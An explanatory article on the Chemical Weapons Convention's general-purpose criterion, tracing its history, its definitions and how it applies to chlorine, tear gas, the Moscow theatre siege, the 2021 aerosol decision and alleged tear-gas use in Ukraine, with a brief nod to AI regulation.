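# The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether a ban by purpose could govern AI

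## What the Convention is and why it bans by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons. States that have joined it, called States Parties, may not develop, make, hold, transfer or use these weapons, and must destroy any they have. The treaty opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, carries it out.

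Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not the chemical is on a list. The same substance can therefore be lawful in a plastics factory and a weapon in an arsenal. People who draft rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a comparable problem, since AI is mostly civilian and companies build most of it. A ban by purpose is one model they could use.

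### Dual-use chemicals and the trouble with a list

Dual-use chemicals have both civilian and weapons uses. Manufacturers need phosgene to make polycarbonate and polyurethane plastics, but armies in the First World War released it as a choking agent, which makes fluid build up in the lungs until the victim in effect drowns. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in some inks and dyes, is not very poisonous itself, but it is a precursor (a chemical that takes part in making a toxic chemical) of sulfur mustard, better known as mustard gas. The OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* lists chlorine and hydrogen cyanide with phosgene as wartime gases on which many commercial products still depend.

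A treaty that listed the chemicals it forbids would go out of date. A list written in 1925 would have included chlorine, phosgene and mustard but no nerve agents. According to the same fact sheet, German chemists first made tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and British chemists developed the V-series, which includes VX, in the 1950s. Each of these would have been legal to make until governments met again and amended the text. A list of poisons would also miss both ingredients of a binary munition. The shell holds one chemical, which need not be lethal, and soldiers insert a second shortly before firing, so the poison forms only after the two have mixed.

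A longer list would ban chemicals that industry needs. Banning phosgene would end production of the plastics made from it, and banning chlorine would do far more damage. The drafters needed a definition that covered any chemical someone might turn into a weapon but still allowed ordinary chemistry. The treaty does have lists, called schedules, but they govern reporting and inspection. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists phosgene in Schedule 3, whose criteria include that industry may produce a chemical in large commercial quantities.

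A ban by purpose is hard to verify, because chemical analysis can show that a tank contains phosgene but not what the owner intends to do with it. The requirement that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose gives inspectors something observable to check, and much of the rest of the Convention exists to produce that kind of evidence.

### From the Geneva Protocol to the Convention

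Governments faced the dual-use problem soon after the First World War. At the League of Nations in 1920, the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to do than for guns and ammunition. The disarmament researcher Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, treats the remark as an early encounter with a problem that delegates could not yet describe properly.

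The experts' subcommittee on chemical warfare at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 was more explicit, reporting in January 1922 that the growing peacetime use of several war gases made it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any of them. Some delegates thought laws might cap the quantities of certain gases, but the majority considered even this unworkable, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The subcommittee would have protected only cities and other large bodies of non-combatants, leaving armies free to gas one another. Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, responded with a resolution against any use of gas in war, which the conference adopted as an article of a treaty that also covered submarines. France refused to ratify the treaty because of its submarine provisions, and it never entered into force.

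Its language on gas survived in the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925. The Protocol bans the wartime use of gas and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It names no chemicals, and the word "analogous" extends the ban to substances that nobody had yet invented, which a list would have missed. The ban could easily be this broad because it covered only use. An army that fires a gas shell at an enemy has shown its purpose, so the drafters needed no test to separate innocent chemicals from weapons. They would have needed one to ban production or stockpiling, both of which the Protocol left legal.

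The Protocol was also a weak promise in other ways. The parties bound themselves only towards one another, which Zanders likens to a contract, and once one side broke it, the other could retaliate in kind. Many governments wrote this into formal reservations when they joined. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the Protocol, read with those reservations, amounts to a ban on first use for the United States and applies only to international armed conflict. It did not cover a government that gassed its own population or a rebel group.

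League experts spent the following years working on the question the Protocol had left open. Because the use of chemical weapons was now unlawful, they had a legal basis for distinguishing prohibited from legitimate production. According to The Trench, the general-purpose criterion first appeared in complete form in the draft treaty considered at the League's disarmament conference of 1932–34. The conference ended without a treaty, and no treaty included the criterion for almost forty years.

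That treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its Article I bans microbial agents and toxins whose type or quantity is not justified by a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but a government breaches the article if it grows more than any peaceful purpose could justify. The article covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Because toxins are chemicals, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes their inclusion as a step towards the chemical ban. In Article IX, the parties also committed to continue negotiating on chemical weapons.

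Those talks took two more decades, partly because the negotiators wanted an inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacked. The text that opened for signature in 1993 kept the earlier treaty's reference to types and quantities and also set out which purposes are permitted. According to the U.S. government's analysis, its definition of a chemical weapon is meant to prohibit "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in types and quantities that permitted purposes cannot justify.

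### The duties in Article I

Article I contains the basic promises and opens with the words "never under any circumstances". The phrase, which comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, removes the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, even against an attacker that never joined the treaty. The promise also holds in civil wars and other purely domestic conflicts, which closes a gap left by the Geneva Protocol. Zanders notes that most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the newer treaties.

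Under paragraph 1, each State Party undertakes never:

- to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone, directly or indirectly;
- to use them;
- to engage in military preparations to use them;
- to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the Convention forbids to a State Party.

The third promise covers planning and training, so a state cannot keep its army ready for chemical war even if its shells are empty. States may still develop and hold means of protection such as masks and antidotes. The fourth promise covers indirect involvement, so a government that helps a company or a private person make a chemical weapon breaks the treaty just as it would by making the weapon itself.

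The remaining paragraphs deal mostly with existing weapons and production facilities. Each State Party must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, those in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and those it abandoned on another State Party's territory. It must also destroy its production facilities, although in exceptional cases of compelling need it may convert one to peaceful use with the agreement of the other States Parties. Paragraph 5 forbids the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

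According to the U.S. government's analysis, the Convention's negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a partly state-owned firm in another State Party. They settled on the phrase "any place under its jurisdiction or control", which applies to places, because international law is fairly clear about which state controls a given territory. A government is therefore responsible for chemical weapons on its territory, whoever owns them, and for weapons it owns or possesses anywhere else.

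### The OPCW and the present state of the ban

The OPCW has three organs. The principal one is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets each year and in which every member has a seat. The Conference elects 41 member states to the Executive Council for two-year terms, and the Council supervises the organisation's work between the Conference's meetings. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has held that post since July 2026.

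The Convention had 193 States Parties when the Conference met in November 2026, the Russian news agency TASS (2026) reported. That total includes a few parties that are not members of the United Nations, among them the State of Palestine. Four UN members have not joined. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Israel and Egypt are in the Middle East, and the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on that region, treats membership by every state as a condition for eliminating chemical weapons worldwide.

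The States Parties have destroyed all the chemical agents they originally declared, a total of 72,304 metric tons from eight states. NACWC, the Indian government's office for the Convention, puts 70,493 tons of this in Category 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals. The United States finished last, and the OPCW confirmed the end of the US destruction programme on 7 July 2023. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, and they have destroyed 74 of these and converted the other 23 to peaceful purposes.

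These figures cover only what governments chose to report. AP (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria, years after the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. The OPCW also has a funding shortfall. With about a quarter of its 2026 budget unpaid, Dallafior asked all divisions of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

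With the declared stockpiles gone, preventing new ones is a larger part of the Convention's work, which requires monitoring an industry that handles toxic chemicals every day for good reasons. The toxicologist Alastair Hay told Chemistry World that inspection of the chemical industry is the main reassurance that countries are not making chemical weapons.

### How the parts fit together

Under the general-purpose criterion, a tank of phosgene at a plastics plant is legal as long as the company means to make plastics with it and holds an amount that makes sense for that purpose. The Convention's schedules sort chemicals by risk and commercial use, and phosgene's place in them determines how much the plant must report and how closely inspectors may look. If the plant's output is above the reporting threshold, the company sends its figures to the National Authority, the government office that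 deals with the OPCW, and the government declares the plant. Inspectors from The Hague may then visit to check whether the declaration is true.

Governments are mainly responsible for enforcing the Convention. It binds states, so each State Party must pass laws under which it can prosecute a company or person who makes a chemical weapon. The OPCW can investigate an alleged attack and report its findings to the States Parties, but it has no police or courts. Heydenrych points out in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that it is not an enforcement agency.

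The ban covers more chemicals than the checks do. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because water treatment and a large part of the chemical industry depend on it. But a soldier who releases it over a town has used a chemical weapon, because the criterion applies to any toxic chemical, listed or not.

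## How the general-purpose criterion defines a chemical weapon

Article I bans "chemical weapons", which Article II defines in three parts: (a) toxic chemicals and their precursors, (b) munitions and devices, and (c) equipment for using those munitions. The general-purpose criterion is in part (a). A participant in the negotiations, writing on the British foreign ministry's blog, counted the criterion among the negotiators' key achievements (FCDO, 2022).

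The three parts of the definition apply "together or separately". A drum of sarin is a chemical weapon even if its owner has no shell to put it in, and a shell built for sarin is one even when empty. A government therefore cannot claim to have no chemical weapons by storing its poison and shells separately.

### Toxic chemicals and precursors

Paragraph 2 of the article defines a toxic chemical as one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so it covers many ordinary products. In *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, the Bradford security scholar Pearson reproduces a list of 21 industrial chemicals, including ammonia, formaldehyde and sulphuric acid, that a British, American and Canadian task force rated as a high hazard in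 1998.

The words "chemical action" exclude harm from heat or blast, so petrol that burns a soldier has not acted as a toxic chemical. The definition also covers sedatives and tear gas, because they cause "temporary incapacitation". It does not mention plants, but the OPCW notes that a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used it to poison people or animals.

The definition covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin, so ricin counts as one whether a castor bean plant or a chemist produced it. It also covers chemicals produced "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere", which includes the poison that forms inside a binary shell.

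Paragraph 3 defines a precursor as any reactant used at any step in making a toxic chemical, by any process. Chlorine, for example, is both toxic itself and a precursor of phosgene. For binary weapons, Article II also defines a "key component" as the precursor that most determines how toxic the final product is and that reacts quickly with the other ingredients.

On their own, these definitions would turn much of the chemical industry into an arsenal. The exception in part (a) prevents that.

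### The exception and its two conditions

Part (a) of the definition covers all toxic chemicals and precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Zanders describes prohibition as the treaty's default and points to the negative wording of "purposes not prohibited".

Under the Convention, a government has to justify its plans by pointing to a purpose that the treaty permits. It cannot argue that they fall outside the definition of a "chemical weapons purpose", because the treaty never defines one.

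Paragraph 9 lists the permitted purposes:

- peaceful purposes, among them industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as training troops to trust their masks;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels, lubricants and cleaners;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control, the limits of which states dispute.

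The list of permitted purposes is closed, although its first entry ends with "other peaceful purposes" and so leaves room for civilian uses that nobody has thought of yet. The list leaves no such room for military uses, and it omits deterrence, for instance. A government that kept nerve agent only to discourage an attack might sincerely intend only defence, but the agent would still be a chemical weapon, because protective purposes must be "directly related to protection" against chemicals.

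The exception for permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", a condition that the OPCW calls the principle of consistency. This is the part of the exception that inspectors can check, by identifying a chemical and weighing it.

"Type" covers the choice of chemical. The U.S. government's analysis gives the example of prison guards trying to recapture escaping prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it, so a stock of nerve gas held for that reason would be a chemical weapon. The chemical's form can matter too, such as whether it is already inside an artillery shell.

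### The test step by step

Part (a) works as a sequence of three questions:

1. Can the chemical kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, or does it take part in making a chemical that can? If not, part (a) does not apply.
2. Does the holder intend it for one of the purposes in paragraph 9? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon, whatever the holder intends.

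In a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), Harvard professors Abram Chayes and Matthew Meselson and the lawyer R. Justin Smith applied these questions to a hypothetical stockpile of 105 mm howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent such as tear gas. Some US officials held that such agents were not chemical weapons. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied that any agent that disables people for a short time causes "temporary incapacitation" and is therefore a toxic chemical.

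They then went through the permitted purposes. Industry, farming and medicine have no use for howitzer shells. Protective training might justify a few, for practice in contaminated surroundings, but not a stockpile. They could think of no other military use except as a method of warfare, and they saw no legitimate police use. The shells were therefore chemical weapons, and a government that had them would need to declare and destroy them.

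Judging the purpose of the shells did not require knowing what any general was planning. The form of the munition ruled out most purposes, and there were too many shells for training.

The test sets no minimum quantity, so one person with a jar of poison can possess a chemical weapon. The US Supreme Court resisted that consequence in *Bond v. United States* (2014), a case about a domestic poisoning.

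### Chlorine in three settings

Chlorine attacks the lungs, so it always counts as a toxic chemical, and whether it is a chemical weapon depends on purpose, type and quantity. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to Zanders, who explained its legal status in 2018 while the OPCW was investigating an attack on Douma in Syria.

Suppose a waterworks uses 50 tonnes of chlorine a year to disinfect a city's drinking water. It keeps 4 tonnes on site, about a month's supply, in commercial cylinders. This chlorine is not a chemical weapon, because its purpose is peaceful, the cylinders are the usual form for that purpose, and the amount matches consumption.

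If the same waterworks holds 500 tonnes, enough for ten years, the quantity no longer fits the purpose of treating water, even if the manager intends to use all of it that way. The exception then fails unless another fact explains the stock. For example, the site might be a depot that also supplies nine other cities, in which case the stock should be compared with the needs of all ten.

Article II does not specify the multiple at which a stock becomes excessive, or whether all 500 tonnes would count as a weapon or only the surplus. In practice, a stock of this size would give officials reason to ask questions. These would normally be national officials, because chlorine is unscheduled and the OPCW receives no routine declarations of it.

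In the third setting, someone takes a single chlorine cylinder from the waterworks and fits it with fins so that a helicopter crew can drop it. The quantity is small compared with what the waterworks uses in a year, but the type fails the test because neither water treatment nor any other purpose in paragraph 9 calls for a cylinder with fins. The chlorine is already a chemical weapon before the helicopter takes off, although it is chemically identical to the gas in the cylinders left behind.

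### Why munitions depend on design

The altered cylinder also falls under part (b), which covers munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" by releasing toxic chemicals. Part (c) adds equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" such munitions. Both parts depend on the object's design and do not use the general-purpose criterion.

A test based on design would not work for chemicals, because it would miss chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which nobody designed to kill. It would cover little beyond purpose-made warfare agents such as sarin. The test can work for shells, because engineers' design choices leave physical evidence that an inspector can examine.

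If the definition judged hardware by its purpose, governments would argue over what each other's guns were for, because most artillery and many aircraft could deliver gas. According to the U.S. government's analysis, "directly" in part (c) means "solely", so general-purpose artillery and aircraft stay outside the definition and states do not have to destroy them. A shell that can spread smoke is also lawful if nobody designed it specifically to release poison. Spray tanks and canisters designed to release poison are chemical weapons even when empty.

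This leaves improvised delivery to part (a). If someone fills an unmodified crop sprayer with nerve agent, the sprayer is not a munition under part (b), because its makers designed it for pesticide. The nerve agent is still a chemical weapon, so its owner has broken the ban. The OPCW's public explanation also lists "dual-use items" as chemical weapons when someone uses or intends them as such. That follows from part (a) for chemicals, but for hardware it is broader than the treaty's wording.

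Paragraph 8 defines a chemical weapons production facility by combining a list with a rule about use. It covers any facility designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the final stage of making certain chemicals. These are the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, and any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and "has no use, above 1 tonne per year" for permitted purposes. A plant that made a newly invented nerve agent would therefore qualify even if the agent were on no list.

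The paragraph exempts plants with a capacity of less than 1 tonne. It also exempts a plant where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product, if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is open to inspection. Without the by-product exemption, a state might have to destroy an ordinary factory because of an impurity.

### The objection that intention is invisible

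One objection to the general-purpose criterion is that a rule about purpose gives governments a reason to lie. A government that wants phosgene for war can claim to want it for plastics, so the criterion would catch only governments that are careless or candid. A list is at least clear, since a chemical is either on it or not.

The problem is harder with a state like Iraq under Saddam Hussein, as Pearson describes it. Most states that sought chemical weapons wanted to be able to retaliate, so they needed agents that would keep for years in storage. Iraq, he argues, wanted to use chemical weapons at a time of its own choosing. A government in that position can do without long-lived agents and turn to more readily available chemicals when it needs them. Having no stockpile also helps it if inspectors arrive at short notice.

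The usual reply is that people infer intentions from evidence all the time. A court trying someone for possessing drugs with intent to supply rarely has a confession, so it looks at the quantity of drugs and any scales or cash found with them. A chemical weapons programme leaves similar evidence. A plant's records may show that it bought far more raw material than its sales can account for, or it may have a production line for filling shells, which a pesticide factory doesn't need. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because honest companies also hide their processes from competitors, but an undeclared building next to a declared plant would need explaining.

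Daniel Feakes, a former OPCW researcher, takes a similar view in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. When one State Party suspects another, the OPCW can carry out a challenge inspection at short notice. Feakes doubts that inspectors would necessarily find a "smoking gun", but he cites the view that they might find a pattern of anomalies that points strongly to a violation. The default in part (a) helps because a government that cannot explain the anomalies has not shown that the exception applies.

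The type of chemical is better evidence of purpose for specialised poisons, while quantity is better evidence for common chemicals. A few milligrams of VX can kill, so even a small research sample is dangerous and quantity is poor evidence of purpose. But VX has almost no peaceful uses, so its mere presence raises questions. Chlorine has so many uses that its presence isn't evidence of a weapon, but an army would need a lot of it and the means to deliver it.

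This leaves the case Pearson describes, where a government relies on ordinary chemicals in ordinary amounts and turns them into weapons at the last moment. Inspectors who visited beforehand might find nothing wrong with the stocks and would need other evidence, such as war plans, trained units or fittings for cylinders. The plans and training would violate Article I, but they are much easier to hide than an arsenal, so the objection still largely holds for a small programme of this kind.

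### How far states apply the criterion

For most toxic chemicals, the Convention leaves it to governments to collect evidence of purpose. Article VI requires each State Party to ensure that anyone on its territory who makes, holds or uses toxic chemicals does so only for permitted purposes. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat concentrates on the chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules. In 2000, the disarmament scholar Julian Perry Robinson, whom Pearson quotes, counted 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals in those schedules.

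Feakes saw several obstacles to giving the Secretariat a larger role. The inspectors' sampling equipment could detect only scheduled chemicals, and states did not have to report transfers of unscheduled ones. Intelligence agencies did much of the monitoring and were reluctant to share what they found. Governments and companies would also have resisted the scrutiny this required.

Some governments tried to limit the Convention to scheduled chemicals. In its analysis, the U.S. government had predicted only that most States Parties would probably look to the schedules to decide what counts as a chemical weapon, even though Article II gives the definition. Zanders wrote in 2018 that Russia tended to emphasise the schedules over the criterion, including in its position on chlorine.

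Parliaments can make the same mistake in national law. If a parliament bans only the listed chemicals, its prosecutors have no case against someone who turns an unlisted one into a weapon, and Feakes warned that such countries could become "safe havens". In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a workshop in Bratislava, Pearson (2002) called the criterion the "heart and soul" of the Convention and the state of national criminal law "grave". Only about 46 per cent of States Parties had told the OPCW what criminal laws they had passed.

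By February 2003, 55 per cent of States Parties had reported to the OPCW, but only 42 of them, or 28 per cent of all parties, had laws covering every key area, according to Sims's *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Of 86 governments that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no legislation to enforce any of the duties in Article I. Sims argued that a national ban must cover everything the treaty bans, so police and prosecutors must be able to act on any toxic chemical, whether or not the treaty lists it.

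At their first Review Conference, in 2003, the States Parties reaffirmed that national measures must apply to all toxic chemicals and precursors except those intended for permitted purposes. Five years later, a speaker at a workshop run by Pugwash (2008), an international network of scientists concerned with disarmament, reported that the share of parties with "comprehensive legislation" had risen from 25 to 50 per cent since that conference. The speaker also suggested using the general-purpose criterion as a benchmark for these laws, so the figure may not show how many of them already contained it.

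The criterion is fairly easy to write into a statute but takes more work to put into practice. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) follows the treaty's definition closely, including the words "except where intended for". OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests applying the criterion through reporting requirements, codes of practice, export controls and better security for chemicals that terrorists might want. In the UNIDIR collection, the political scientist Alexander Kelle argued that the criterion already covered new technologies and that states still lacked a way to agree on practical rules for applying it.

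In a later article, Pearson proposes drawing on chemical safety regulation. Governments already regulate toxic substances to protect workers, the public and the environment, on a much larger scale than the OPCW does. The European Union's inventory of chemicals on its market between 1971 and 1981 lists 100,195 substances. Safety regulators do not focus on weapons, but a regulator that knew how much chlorine a waterworks normally buys could notice an order for ten times as much.

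## Riot control, policing and defence research as permitted purposes

The strength of a ban by purpose depends on which purposes it permits. The general-purpose criterion does not stop a government that can pass off a chemical weapon as police equipment or defence research. Governments have disagreed about what the permitted purposes cover since before the treaty entered into force.

### Tear gas in policing and in war

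Article II, paragraph 9(d), permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", so police may use CS, a common tear gas, on a violent crowd. Article I, paragraph 5, forbids the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare", which prohibits a soldier from throwing a CS grenade into an enemy trench.

Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not listed in any schedule and quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that "disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". A laboratory can test whether a chemical fits that description. The Convention does not define "law enforcement" or "method of warfare", and most disputes concern those two phrases.

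An early dispute was about whether tear gas could be a chemical weapon. Stephen Ledogar, the US representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, told the Senate in 1994 that it could not. He argued that this was why the treaty defines riot control agents separately from chemical weapons. On his reading, the only limit is paragraph 5, which bars states from using tear gas as a method of warfare, so a state may produce any amount and load it into artillery shells.

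Chayes, Meselson and Smith rejected this view in their statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, because they counted tear gas as a toxic chemical. Ledogar's side could reply that paragraph 5 would then be redundant, since the criterion would already ban tear gas in war. Chayes, Meselson and Smith's explanation was that the United States had long held that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, so the drafters made the implicit ban explicit to prevent anyone from claiming the same of the new treaty.

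The Convention's text supports the critics of Ledogar's reading. Paragraph 9(d) lists riot control as a permitted purpose, and tear gas would not need that permission if the criterion did not apply to it. The critics also warned that his reading would let armies build tear gas into their training and doctrine, which might gradually lead them back to more dangerous chemicals.

### Defensive uses by soldiers

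The United States also wanted to keep some military uses of tear gas. Executive Order 11850, from the 1970s, allows US forces to use riot control agents "in defensive military modes to save lives". Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed a test for which such uses are methods of warfare. Any use against enemy combatants would count, whatever the motive, but use against non-combatants would count only if a commander meant it to advance a specific military objective.

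They applied the test to the examples in the order:

| Use in the executive order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling rioting prisoners of war | Lawful | Prisoners are non-combatants, and ending a riot has little to do with winning the war |
| Gassing civilians whom the enemy uses to screen an attack | Unlawful | The gas also hits enemy troops, and removing their cover is a military objective |
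| Rescue missions in remote areas, for example for downed aircrews | Lawful in some cases | Soldiers may not use the gas on enemy combatants |
| Protecting convoys behind the front from riots, terrorists or paramilitaries | Lawful in some cases | It becomes unlawful if the attackers are fighting as part of a war |

Chayes, Meselson and Smith concluded that the treaty permitted nearly all the uses of riot control agents that the United States then intended. The hardest case is an attack screened by civilians, because tear gas might spare people whom soldiers would otherwise shoot. They doubted that it would help much, since civilians who cannot see or breathe properly will struggle to find shelter from gunfire. They also expected armies to misuse a humanitarian exception by claiming to be saving lives, so their rule for combatants applies whatever the motive.

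They proposed a similar limit on law enforcement. Without it, a government fighting rebels could say that it was enforcing its criminal law, and its army could use tear gas throughout a civil war. Under their guidelines, no method of warfare could count as law enforcement. A state could claim to be enforcing its law only where international law gives it that power, normally on its own territory or with the consent of the state concerned.

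### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces released an aerosol into the building to knock out everyone inside and then stormed it. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY, an Indian news site. Russia's health minister said the aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that doctors use for pain relief and anaesthesia. British government scientists later found traces of two related opioids, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

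These drugs act on the central nervous system, while tear gas mainly irritates the eyes, skin and airways. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and watches their breathing, but nobody can do that for a theatre full of people. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, found that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. The aerosol spreads unevenly, and people react differently to the same dose. The drug must also work before a gunman can respond, so a dose that reliably stops the gunman may kill a hostage who is smaller or sitting closer to a vent.

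Freeing hostages in one's own capital is law enforcement by almost any definition, so the legal dispute was about which chemicals that purpose allows. The word "including" in paragraph 9(d) implies that law enforcement is broader than riot control, which suggests that police may use other chemicals too. Chayes, Meselson and Smith had argued eight years before the siege that only riot control agents were the right type of chemical for law enforcement. Their one exception was for court-ordered executions, which could use any chemical outside Schedule 1. The treaty rules out Schedule 1 chemicals for law enforcement.

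They also pointed out that a state must declare the chemicals it holds for riot control, but not those it holds for other kinds of law enforcement. Several states were developing new disabling chemicals at the time, and these were unlikely to appear on any schedule. A government could therefore keep an incapacitating drug for its police without declaring it, and other governments would have no way to judge whether policing was the real purpose. The US State Department said in 2021 that it had long worried about countries hiding offensive work in this way.

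### The 2021 decision on aerosols

In March 2021, the Executive Council voted to recommend a text on the question to the Conference of the States Parties. On 1 December, the Conference decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) does not restrict other permitted purposes, so hospitals may still use these drugs. It also does not address other ways of delivering them, such as injection. Because the understanding rests on current science, the Conference asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the subject under review.

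The vote was 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). A decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which excludes abstentions. If they had counted, the proposal would have fallen one vote short. Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, Laos, Nicaragua, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Indonesia and South Africa were among those that abstained.

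Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), also made for China, Russia and Syria, sets out the opponents' legal case. They argued that the Convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose, and that a decision removing one method would change the parties' obligations and so amend the Convention. The Russian ambassador, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2021), had already accused the sponsors of circumventing Article XV, under which a single negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment. The four delegations concluded that the Conference had exceeded its powers and that its decision had no legal effect on them.

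Supporters could answer that the Conference did not change the treaty's text. Article VIII allows it to take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, and the criterion already required the type of chemical to fit the purpose. The Conference applied that condition to drugs that cannot be dosed safely through the air. This is a good argument on the substance, but it does not resolve the procedural concern, because a majority could use the same method to narrow other permitted purposes. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained over procedure and said it did not object to efforts to prohibit such aerosols.

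Shulgin also complained that the decision named no chemicals. He told TASS that about 10,000 substances could be involved, including some used in agriculture and pharmaceuticals. But the decision covers only one way of using them, for one purpose, so it doesn't restrict their use by farmers or drug companies. A list of named drugs would also have missed any that chemists designed later.

Even supporters disagreed about the decision's legal force. According to Quinn's *OPCW* (2021), a summary of the session, a delegate from South Korea, which voted in favour, said the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. The State Department thought the vote had effectively ended the exemption. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a legal commentary from Law in Action, notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound. The decision makes it harder for a government to defend such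 an aerosol in public, but it is less clear that it could settle a legal dispute with Russia.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has revived the question of tear gas on the battlefield. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using gas grenades to force soldiers out of trenches and shelters so that they can be attacked with conventional weapons. The grenades contain CS or CN, both tear gases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*. A soldier would soon recover from the gas in the open air, but he would be exposed to gunfire there. If the accusation is true, this use of tear gas is a method of warfare even on Ledogar's narrow reading.

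The OPCW has examined samples at Ukraine's request. Its Technical Secretariat made three technical assistance visits, and OPCW-approved laboratories found riot control agents in the samples, according to Ukraine (2026). In the first case, reported in November 2024, two laboratories independently found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench, according to Ukrinform's *OPCW finds traces of toxic chemical in Russian grenade fragments*. These results did not show which army had used the chemical.

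Ukraine tried to fill that gap with a 79-page national report on one attack, near the village of Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 20 September 2024. It sent the report to the other States Parties on 17 November 2026. Investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that, they say, shows a drone dropping the grenade used in the attack. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they also traced this type of grenade from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes the investigation as the first to connect the gas found in Ukraine to the Russian military.

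Ukraine has recorded a much larger total of 14,189 cases since February 2023, and 3,664 soldiers sought medical help after these incidents, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). OPCW laboratories have tested samples from only a few incidents, so the total depends on Ukraine's own records.

Britain accepted the report's findings. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it called the methodology credible and said that Russia was violating Article I. It also noted that the Technical Secretariat had confirmed that the methods met the Secretariat's standards. The Secretariat thereby endorsed the procedure but did not find Russia guilty. Britain wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. It joined 33 other countries and the European Union in a similar call, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens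 of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

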